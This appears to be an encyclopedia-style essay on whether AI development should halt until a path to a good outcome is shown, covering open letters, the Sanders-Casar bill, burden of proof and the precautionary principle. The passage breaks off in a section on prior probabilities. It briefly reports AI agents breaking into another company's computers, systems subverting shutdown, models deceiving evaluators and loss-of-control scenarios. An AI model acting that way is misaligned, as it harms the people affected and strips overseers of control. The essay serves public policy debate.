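# The case for and against halting AI development when no path to a good outcome has been demonstrated

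## What is being proposed, and the argument for it

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have called for a halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). A halt is any enforced stop. A pause is a halt meant to end, a moratorium lasts until stated conditions hold, and a ban has no planned end. Some supporters think they can foresee the disaster a halt would prevent. Others argue only that nobody knows how building AI far more capable than people would turn out, that nobody has demonstrated a path to a good outcome, and that this is reason enough to stop. Opponents reply that uncertainty is no reason to stop, that good paths exist, that people will die because of the delay, or that a halt without its own plan would achieve nothing.

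The dispute began in open letters and had reached the United States Congress by autumn 2026. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, were also arguing for slower progress, but not for a halt.

### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence looks nearer than it did in 2023 because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Better systems speed up the research that produces still better systems, and this cycle, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could accelerate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could become capable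 of it "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult because modern systems get their behaviour from a training process rather than from rules written line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and engineers can only partly say what those numbers encode. Testing helps, but it has limits. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

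Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, falls short of this because people discovered the intrusion and could still respond. Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a December 2025 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, about a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Alignment alone might not remove the danger. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understand its decisions.

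### The proposals

The debate became public in 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, responded in TIME the same month. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That October, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which drew more than 70,000 signatures.

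The demand then moved into politics. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, and the following month he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) summarises it. Meanwhile, people inside the industry called for a slower, milder approach. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Amodei (2026) took up its theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

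| Text and date | What would stop | When the stop would end |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 22 March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, at all labs | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 29 March 2023 | New large training runs worldwide, including those of governments and militaries | No end date |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, book, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, worldwide | No end date |
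| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders, 10 August 2026 | "AI development" at three companies | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and separately all advanced AI development | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, once a new federal regulator has rules in place |
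| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Nothing yet; the US government would support work on tools for slowing down | Does not apply |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities would advance more slowly | No fixed date |

In the letter of March 2023, signatories including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell explicitly stated that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted labs to use a more limited six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They set a demanding standard, that systems following the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not say what should happen if nobody could meet it in six months.

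Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, might take thirty years or more. He therefore called for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would fall as training methods improve. Governments would track every graphics processor (the type of chip on which AI runs) sold and, as a last resort, destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

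The 2025 statement and the 2026 bill both target superintelligence, but they would forbid different things. The Future of Life Institute describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The summary by Sanders and Casar covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's performance threshold is much lower, since a system would only have to match humans across a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as a person at all kinds of tasks), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Read literally,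 the permanent ban might already cover Astra, in which case the new agency would have to supervise its destruction.

The sponsors may not intend that. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, sets a higher threshold: systems that "surpass human intelligence". It also includes systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Axios noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that they unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. The penalties are clearer than the definition, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for firms.

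In his August letter, Sanders argues instead from the companies' own pledges, which he quotes. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta each promised to stop development at a "critical" level if safeguards were missing. Sanders says the critical moment has come and asks the companies to keep their word. A company could accept that argument without accepting any general view about uncertainty.

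The employees asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development, and they left open whether anyone should use them. In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

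On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed specific delays. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90, and that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that society should limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities, with safeguards in place before each successive threshold. Neither company wanted to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

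Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed the next day on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If negotiation fails and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the race allows. Sanders repeated both of his demands, the pause and the ban, on the Senate floor on 2 December, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

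### The argument, premise by premise

Most of the demands for a halt draw on an argument that needs no proof of any particular disaster. It is a prior case, in the sense that it rests on what people do not know before they build. Put in order, it runs:

1. AI systems may soon exceed what people can control.
2. The outcome of building such systems is highly uncertain, and a bad outcome could be irreversible.
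3. Nobody has demonstrated a path by which building them turns out well.
4. People should not take a step that could be irreversibly bad until someone has demonstrated a path to a good outcome.
5. A halt is achievable, and it does not itself lead somewhere as bad.
6. Therefore development should stop until someone has demonstrated such a path.

Proponents usually state the three claims about AI and go straight to the conclusion. They tend not to state the rule about proof or the claim that a halt would work, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

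A significant number of the people who build AI think it may soon exceed human control. "Pacing the Frontier" warns of a "real risk" that capabilities will outrun the ability to understand or control them. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave a similar warning in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which also reported new calls in Congress for a pause. Some critics regard such warnings as another form of industry hype. People who think AI is decades away from exceeding human control have little reason to stop work now.

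A different objection, to the premise about uncertainty, is that uncertainty covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who argues from uncertainty therefore has to explain why disaster should be given a high probability or, if no probability can honestly be given, how to choose without one. Amodei also denies that the risk is fixed like the odds of a dice roll, because he thinks the people who build AI can make disaster less likely by building it well.

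Much then depends on what counts as a demonstrated path. A reasonable standard is a stated sequence of steps to a good outcome, with evidence for each step that informed critics could check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to conceding that no such path exists. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His remark concerns the present pace and leaves open whether a slower route would work. Amodei thinks it would, and that the risks can become "very small" with careful training, better tools for looking inside models and a willingness to hold models back. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The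 complaint is fair about the opening of Amodei's essay, where he lists what safety depends on but offers no evidence that the listed measures would work on a superintelligence.

The argument depends most on its rule about proof. The Future of Life Institute stated a version of it in 2023, saying that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Amodei starts from the opposite default. He believes that safe building is possible, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which side should give way when neither can prove its claim. Critics of the rule add that it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. People die every year of diseases that advanced AI might help cure, so at some level of risk, building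 must be better than never building.

Objections to the halt itself are mostly practical. Rivals might continue development. Computing power and methods might accumulate during the halt and allow a sudden jump when development resumes. Enforcement might concentrate power in dangerous hands. Waiting also has downsides, which are justified only if people use the time to make AI safer or to learn something that would change the decision.

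A last objection to the word "until" in the conclusion is that a halt with no agreed purpose may never end. The word also separates this argument from the permanent half of the Sanders-Casar bill. The lack of a path today is a reason to wait for one. Opponents who want to rule out superintelligence forever must also argue either that no safe path can exist or that people should not take it even if it does.

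### Two meanings of "no good path"

Supporters and opponents of a halt both complain that nobody has a plan, but they mean different things. Supporters mean that nobody has shown how building superintelligence goes well, which is the premise of the prior case for a halt. Opponents mean that nobody has shown how halting goes well, including who would enforce it, what would happen in the meantime, and how the world would get from there to a good future. Their complaint counts against a halt, or at least against a halt without a plan.

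Yudkowsky writes in TIME that nobody has proposed a plan for building superhuman AI and surviving. He applies the same test to the six-month pause, which he says he would back if there were a plan for Earth to survive that needed only those six months, but there is none. His own proposal has definite steps, but in comments added two days later he admitted that he did not expect governments to adopt it. The employees of the AI companies also concede that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI development, so they asked for tools before asking for a slowdown.

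If the lack of a demonstrated path to a good outcome were enough to rule an option out, it would rule out both building and halting, and the world has to do one or the other to some degree. Defenders of the prior case therefore need a reason to treat the two differently. The natural one is reversibility, since a government can lift a halt, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped control. This is a good reason, but a halt can also do irreversible harm, because people may die waiting for a cure and a country that falls behind a rival may not catch up.

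### Certain doom and unacceptable uncertainty

Yudkowsky argues mostly from a forecast of catastrophe rather than from uncertainty. He thinks the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is the death of everyone on Earth, "the obvious thing that would happen", and the 2025 book extends the forecast to any builder who relies on present methods and understanding. Others who call for action put the risk much lower. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

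The two positions need different support. Someone who is nearly sure of doom needs no special rule about proof, since almost anybody would refuse a step that will almost surely kill everyone. The weak point is the forecast, which has to survive every argument that alignment may be easier than it looks. Someone who claims only that the uncertainty is unacceptable can leave the forecast open, but relies much more on the rule that builders must first demonstrate a path to a good outcome. This second position makes a weaker claim about the world, and refuting the forecast does not refute it. A reader who finds Yudkowsky wildly overconfident may still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

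Even people who are confident that AI will lead to disaster sometimes use the weaker argument that uncertainty is reason enough to stop. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares described experts as divided between those who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it at 90% or more, and said that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way. Yudkowsky uses the same argument on the side question of whether AI might become conscious, writing that people who cannot tell whether they are creating a self-aware being do not know what they are doing and should stop.

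In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) illustrates this reasoning with a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his first version, Amodei proposes slowing to 50 km/h; Häggström changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period. Häggström argues that the only sane course is to stop the car, and that the driver can see this without estimating the distance to the edge. The analogy rests on the assumptions that a parked car is safe and that stopping does little harm. The choice is harder if a passenger needs a hospital or a second car is racing alongside, though neither makes 90 km/h a sensible speed.

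## Who has to prove what

The driver in Häggström's fog cannot show that the road ahead is safe, and a passenger who wants him to stop cannot show that it leads over the edge, but one of them has to give way. A burden of proof determines which side loses the argument if neither proves its claim. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so a defendant goes free if the evidence is inconclusive.

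The rule must also set how much proof is enough. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that building some AI system would be safe. The system can't be built if builders must show safety with 95% confidence, but it can if opponents must show danger with 95% confidence. At that standard, who bears the burden decides every case in which the chance of safety is between 5% and 95%. At a standard of just over 50%, it would decide almost no cases, because the side favoured by the evidence would win either way. Everyone in the debate about superintelligence falls within the 5% to 95% range except those who are nearly certain of doom or of safety, which is why so much of the debate is about who has to prove what.

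The same question comes up when companies test their models. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on tests for dangerous abilities, objects that some evaluators assume a model is safe if they find no evidence of danger. They may have found none because they had little time and the wrong tests. It argues that companies should have to prove safety instead. One reply, *Reframing the burden of proof*, accepts the norm but prefers to call it a "burden of evidence", since a company would probably report that it had spent a certain amount of effort attacking its own model and had found no problems. Such a report is very close to the result the first essay objected to. If builders can meet the burden by looking for problems and finding none, moving it to them changes little except who does the looking.

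Some critics would drop the phrase "burden of proof" altogether. They think it excuses one side from giving reasons and hides a choice about whether to compare AI to earlier new technologies or to an approaching asteroid. They would prefer that each side state its starting probability and defend it. That is good advice about what to believe, but a policy still needs a default, because companies will either train larger models or not while people argue about the probabilities.

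### The presumption in favour of new technology

Opponents of a halt usually place the burden of proof on whoever proposes one. Governments don't pause most new technologies, so anyone who wants an exception for AI should show clearly that a halt would do far more good than harm. Opponents argue that technology has done more than almost anything else to make people healthier and richer, and that much of it would never have arrived if every inventor had had to prove it safe in advance. Even some people who favour slowing AI accept this presumption against halting new technologies. They worry that the popular arguments for a slowdown, about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, would have counted just as heavily against many technologies that posed no comparable danger.

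The presumption is somewhat stronger because a halt would require force. Governments would have to forbid work that is now legal and punish people who continued it, and those who want to use force are normally expected to justify it first.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint would not be unusual. She lists valuable technologies slowed by concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Grace concludes that people commonly slow technologies down out of caution, even when the caution is probably excessive.

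Her list counters the claim that a halt would be unprecedented. It is weaker evidence against the presumption, because she chose the cases for being exceptions and guessed at their economic value. Most also involved slow progress or restricted use, and few come close to a worldwide stop. One of her examples supports the other side. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If an earlier vaccine would have worked, the ban led to many avoidable deaths.

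One compromise divides the burden of proof into two stages. Critics must first show that a technology of this kind could be catastrophic. Once they have, each maker must show that its own system is safe. Nuclear weapons are an example. After physicists had made the theoretical case that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, it would have been foolish to wait until Hiroshima to ask the builders how they would prevent accidents.

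Supporters of the compromise think that expert concern about AI has already met the first stage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could trigger a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This shows that informed people take the danger seriously, though "could" leaves open how likely they think it is. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote as an opponent, contrasts the certain benefits of AI with the lack of any consensus that it threatens human existence. He would delay regulation until regulators know more. His advice is sound if regulators learn enough before the danger arrives, but people disagree about whether they will.

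### Making builders show that AI is safe

In a 2023 article in Nautilus magazine, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the public policy lawyer Tam Hunt argue that companies should have to prove their AI products are safe, and that the public should not have to prove them unsafe. They want "positive proof of safety before real-world deployment", and they complain that firms such as OpenAI released their tools without having to provide any.

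They also set the highest possible standard of proof, finding it unacceptable, with so much at stake, to have "only probabilistic confidence" that people can control an AI. Yet they argue that nobody could ever meet this standard for a superintelligence. To control one, people would need to explain and predict its choices and verify both the explanations and the predictions, but anyone able to predict its choices would have to be about as intelligent as it is. If they are right, requiring proof of control amounts to a ban, and the burden of proof adds nothing to their argument. In 2023 the two men asked only for a pause, but by September 2026 Yampolskiy had told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause was not enough and that it had to be "a permanent ban".

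Their argument from prediction is weaker than it looks. A spectator cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will beat a novice, so people may be able to foresee whether the result will be good even if they cannot foresee each action. The two men also admit that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and ordinary software, which the world relies on every day.

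Other proposals would require evidence that a developer might be able to supply. *Affirmative safety* (2024) draws on risk management in other high-risk fields, such as nuclear power. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the developer would have to make a positive case that its activities stay below that level. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards, which he says is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

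Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on superintelligence, prefers the comparison with medicine. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an unofficial write-up of a debate, he would make companies show that a system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, cannot overthrow the government and will not escape human control. Regulators would not have to define superintelligence. Similarly, a drug company has to run trials and supply numbers, but the regulator doesn't have to list every possible side effect beforehand. This would avoid the problem with the Sanders-Casar bill's definition, though somebody would still have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to need approval.

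Drugs, aircraft and reactors all need official approval before the public is exposed to them, and part of the reason applies to AI too. The maker knows the most about the product, while the harm may fall on people who had no part in designing it. But those regulators know roughly what good evidence looks like. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, and doctors can give a drug to a few volunteers, then to more, and count how many fall ill. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence, because a system that behaves well during a test might not continue to do so once it has real power.

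A failed drug trial harms the volunteers, but a failed trial of a superintelligence might harm everyone. If the system could do damage while still in the laboratory, approval before release would come too late. Hunt and Yampolskiy write about deployment, and Druzin and colleagues about placing products on the market, but their reasoning implies requiring approval before training. That would intrude much more on research, since the regulator would have to judge a system that does not exist yet.

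Some opponents of a halt would accept an approval process for AI because developers would seek approval for one system at a time, whereas a general halt, they say, requires developers to prove that powerful AI can be safe in the abstract. The two policies are more alike than this distinction suggests. If the law forbids anyone to build until a regulator agrees, and no application succeeds, development stops. If one does succeed, that developer may go ahead. Since nobody yet knows what would prove a superintelligence safe, a literal demand for proof would amount to a ban for now, even if it were called an approval process.

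How high to set the standard then matters more than who has to meet it. *Reframing the burden of proof* includes the reply that rigorous rules might stop a responsible developer from being first and let a less responsible one take its place. Carlsmith worries about standards that nobody can meet in reasonable time, such as a formal proof or a near-total consensus, because during a halt people go on dying of other causes and other threats to civilisation remain. He would weigh the benefit of each further delay against its harm, and apply the standard afresh at every new level of capability. His position differs from those in both of the Future of Life Institute's texts.

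### The precautionary principle

Hunt and Yampolskiy call their demand the precautionary principle, but the name covers rules of very different strength. Under the weak form, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments adopted its best-known statement in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Under the strong form, nobody may act until they have shown that the action is safe. The United Nations came close to this in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their possible harm.

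The weak form is hard to reject. It rules out only the bad argument that a government should do nothing about a danger because scientists are not yet sure of it. In the 1991 climate negotiations, the spokesman for small island states said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." But the weak form does not tell a government what to do. A government could satisfy it by requiring tests of new models or paying for safety research, without stopping anything. The argument for a halt needs the strong form to support premise 4, that people should not take a possibly irreversible step until someone has demonstrated a good path.

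Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human existence. They base this duty on the human right to life together with precaution, which they say has become a general principle of law. They cite a 2011 opinion in which an international seabed tribunal said that the duty of care applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which holds that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The duty falls on governments, because human rights law does not yet bind companies directly.

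They argue that a state must keep assessing the risk, cooperate with other states and set up a legal framework for licensing, securing and supervising the activity. They leave the particular rules to others, and their argument does not require a halt. They also admit that the strong form has not yet won enough international support to count as law. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant but declined to treat it as reversing the burden of proof.

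The three lawyers nevertheless think it logical to move the burden of proof to AI developers. They borrow an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. This is a good reason for making companies disclose what they know about their existing models. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, since nobody has the relevant information yet.

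Their more modest claim is also open to doubt. Most of the legal authorities they cite concern the environment, public health or industrial hazards, and in 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Extending it to AI is an argument about how the law should develop. The principle is stronger as a defence. Trade tribunals have let governments act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources, so a country that restricted dangerous AI products could use precaution to answer a complaint from its trading partners.

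People who rely on precaution disagree about what it requires. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) applies it to general intelligence itself. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already threaten their own survival, so he considers its survival value unproven. He thinks a well-aligned AI would have the same liability, so evidence of alignment would not remove the worry. But he infers only a duty of caution, and says he does not want AI research abandoned. Survival time is an odd standard for policy, since most people care about more than how long a species lasts. Still, his position shows that someone can believe uncertainty creates a duty without believing that the duty is to stop.

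### Does the strong form forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. As Druzin and colleagues quote him, the principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Applied to AI, it forbids building superintelligence, because nobody has shown that doing so is safe. It forbids a halt for the same reason, since a halt might do serious harm by delaying cures or handing an advantage to a dangerous rival. It also forbids a slower pace, which would delay some cures and still carry some risk of catastrophe. The strong form gives a clear answer only to someone who ignores one side's risks.

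Both supporters of a halt and opponents who complain that a halt has no plan can therefore appeal to the strong form. Defenders of a halt usually try to break this tie by pointing to irreversibility, but the death of a patient waiting for a cure is as irreversible as a death caused by an AI. Extinction differs in its scale and in leaving nobody to correct the mistake, whereas the survivors of a misguided halt could resume development.

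The decision has to take into account how likely a catastrophe is, as well as how bad it would be. Almost nobody would accept a hundred-year halt to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. The tie-breaker works for those who think that catastrophe is reasonably likely or that a halt would sacrifice little, but it will not persuade someone who doubts both. It also depends on people being able to end the halt. It therefore supports a pause with a workable exit much better than a permanent ban, or a halt whose enforcement leaves somebody with power that others cannot take back.

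Druzin and colleagues report that Sunstein himself accepted a role for precaution when people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which they cannot assign probabilities. He thought that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" in such cases, and called this rule the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It is related to the rules for choosing by the worst outcome. Critics of AI regulation who cite his book against precaution therefore overstate how much it supports them.

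The exception has limits. Sunstein wanted regulators to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends, which is a test of cost-effectiveness. A cost-benefit test would also require the protection to be worth its cost. Even under the less demanding cost-effectiveness test, a supporter of a halt has to show that licensing or outside inspection could not give the same protection at lower cost. If a halt carried its own risk of catastrophe, for example through a war over enforcement, the exception would apply to both sides and no longer break the tie.

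### Risks that nobody agreed to

Another argument for putting the burden of proof on builders is based on consent. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone on Earth to some risk of death. Almost none of those people have agreed to it, and they cannot opt out by declining to use the product. On this view, the company wrongs them even if the odds are good and all goes well, much as a surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds.

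The argument would apply even to a company that was sure a rival would build the same system. Carlsmith mentions one reason a developer might leave the race, which is the judgement that it is unacceptable to destroy humanity oneself, even if somebody else will do it anyway. Ordinary remedies don't help much either, because after an extinction there would be no court to order compensation and nobody to receive it.

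Taken literally, though, a rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid much of ordinary life. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people under the flight path, without asking them. Societies permit this because the risk to each person is small, most people share in the benefits, and a public authority has set the rules. Most people might share in the benefits of superintelligence too. But if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near the 10–20% that Hinton has suggested, the risk to each person is not small, and no public authority has so far approved a risk of that size.

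Opponents answer that a halt also harms people who have not agreed to it. In the discussion thread *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant argues for speeding AI up because medical breakthroughs "could save billions of lives". If that is true, some patients would die because of a halt.

A defender of the halt might say that failing to save someone is less serious than killing them. That distinction matters to most people, but it fits this case imperfectly, because an enforced halt would go beyond withholding help and stop willing scientists from developing treatments for willing patients. Drug approval is a closer comparison, because governments already make patients wait for medicines that might save them. Grace points out that many people died while the covid vaccines went through their trials.

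Patients can reasonably ask to take an untested drug when the danger falls mainly on themselves. Nobody can accept the risks of superintelligence on behalf of other people, so in that respect the case for making builders get permission is stronger than the case for making patients wait. But if every person had a veto, nobody could build and nobody could enforce a halt, which is the same paralysis Sunstein describes. Consent on this scale has to mean a decision by institutions that answer to the people affected. The decision can't be left to the companies, or to any single government, because no government can speak for the whole world. Building could go ahead if those institutions approved it.

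Public opinion offers some guidance on what people would accept, but it is easy to misread. The 70,000 signatures on the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because the signatories chose themselves. A representative survey avoids that problem, but its wording can still assume who bears the burden of proof. Asking whether companies should wait until superintelligence is proven safe puts the burden on the builders, while asking whether governments should delay new cures puts it on those who want a halt. Many people could honestly answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

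## What probability to start from when no good path is known

Several of the arguments about precaution depended on how likely a catastrophe is, and deciding who bears the burden of proof doesn't answer that. Some people decide whether to halt development without using a probability. Everyone else needs one to start from, and people on both sides have tried to derive it from ignorance alone.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

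In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), published the same month as the Future of Life Institute's letter, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that people should go ahead anyway. He pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. The press brought the scientific revolution and perhaps the religious wars of the seventeenth century, but he thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also distrusted long arguments about doom. He thought people who keep making them talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future society.

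The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, but that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. Alexander thought people had made the same mistake about powerful AI for years, treating their ignorance of when it would arrive as a reason to think it was far off.

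Cowen called this "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway, and had left out both China and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be assigned probabilities. The complaint is partly fair. Cowen had considered whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and replied that staying on the ground was not an option because Americans' long period of stability was ending with or without AI. If he is right, a halt would not preserve that stability, and people are choosing between two uncertain futures. But that gives no reason to think AI is safe. Alexander's criticism holds where Cowen discusses the danger directly, because a true agnostic can't call extinction "a distant possibility" or predict, as Cowen did in the same post, that the good will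 "considerably outweigh the bad".

Leopold Aschenbrenner objected in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that Cowen had also wrongly called recent AI progress unpredictable, since some people did predict it. That should reduce confidence in Cowen's agnosticism a little. But a technology's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. For example, an observer in 1460 could have predicted cheaper books without predicting the Reformation.

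Alexander's point applies equally in the other direction. Not knowing what will happen is no better a reason to conclude that everyone will probably die, since the aliens might want to share their technology. Premise 2 of the prior case, that the outcome is highly uncertain, therefore cannot show that catastrophe is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that badly specified goals, weak oversight and competition could do severe harm, but argues that supporters of the extinction forecast must also show how that harm would become permanent despite safeguards and chances to recover. By the standard that supporters of a halt apply to builders, the path to catastrophe has not been demonstrated either.

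In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that nobody could prove or disprove the forecasts of extinction. Nobody would be left to confirm such a forecast, but people can test parts of it, such as whether models deceive their evaluators. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, objects more specifically that producing a lethal virus takes many steps in the right order, and one misplaced step ruins the attempt. If a plot needs five independent steps and each has a 70% chance of working, it succeeds about 17% of the time. But in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton speaks of "countless other ways" an AI could get rid of people. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance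 that at least one works. Each good outcome also requires many things to go right, but there may be many such outcomes. Forecasters will therefore tend to reach a lower probability if they describe one long chain of steps than if they list many alternatives.

### Equal weights

Under the principle of indifference, people should give every outcome the same probability when they have no reason to favour any. Alexander relies on it when he says someone totally uncertain whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should answer 50%. If AI can turn out either well or catastrophically, the rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe.

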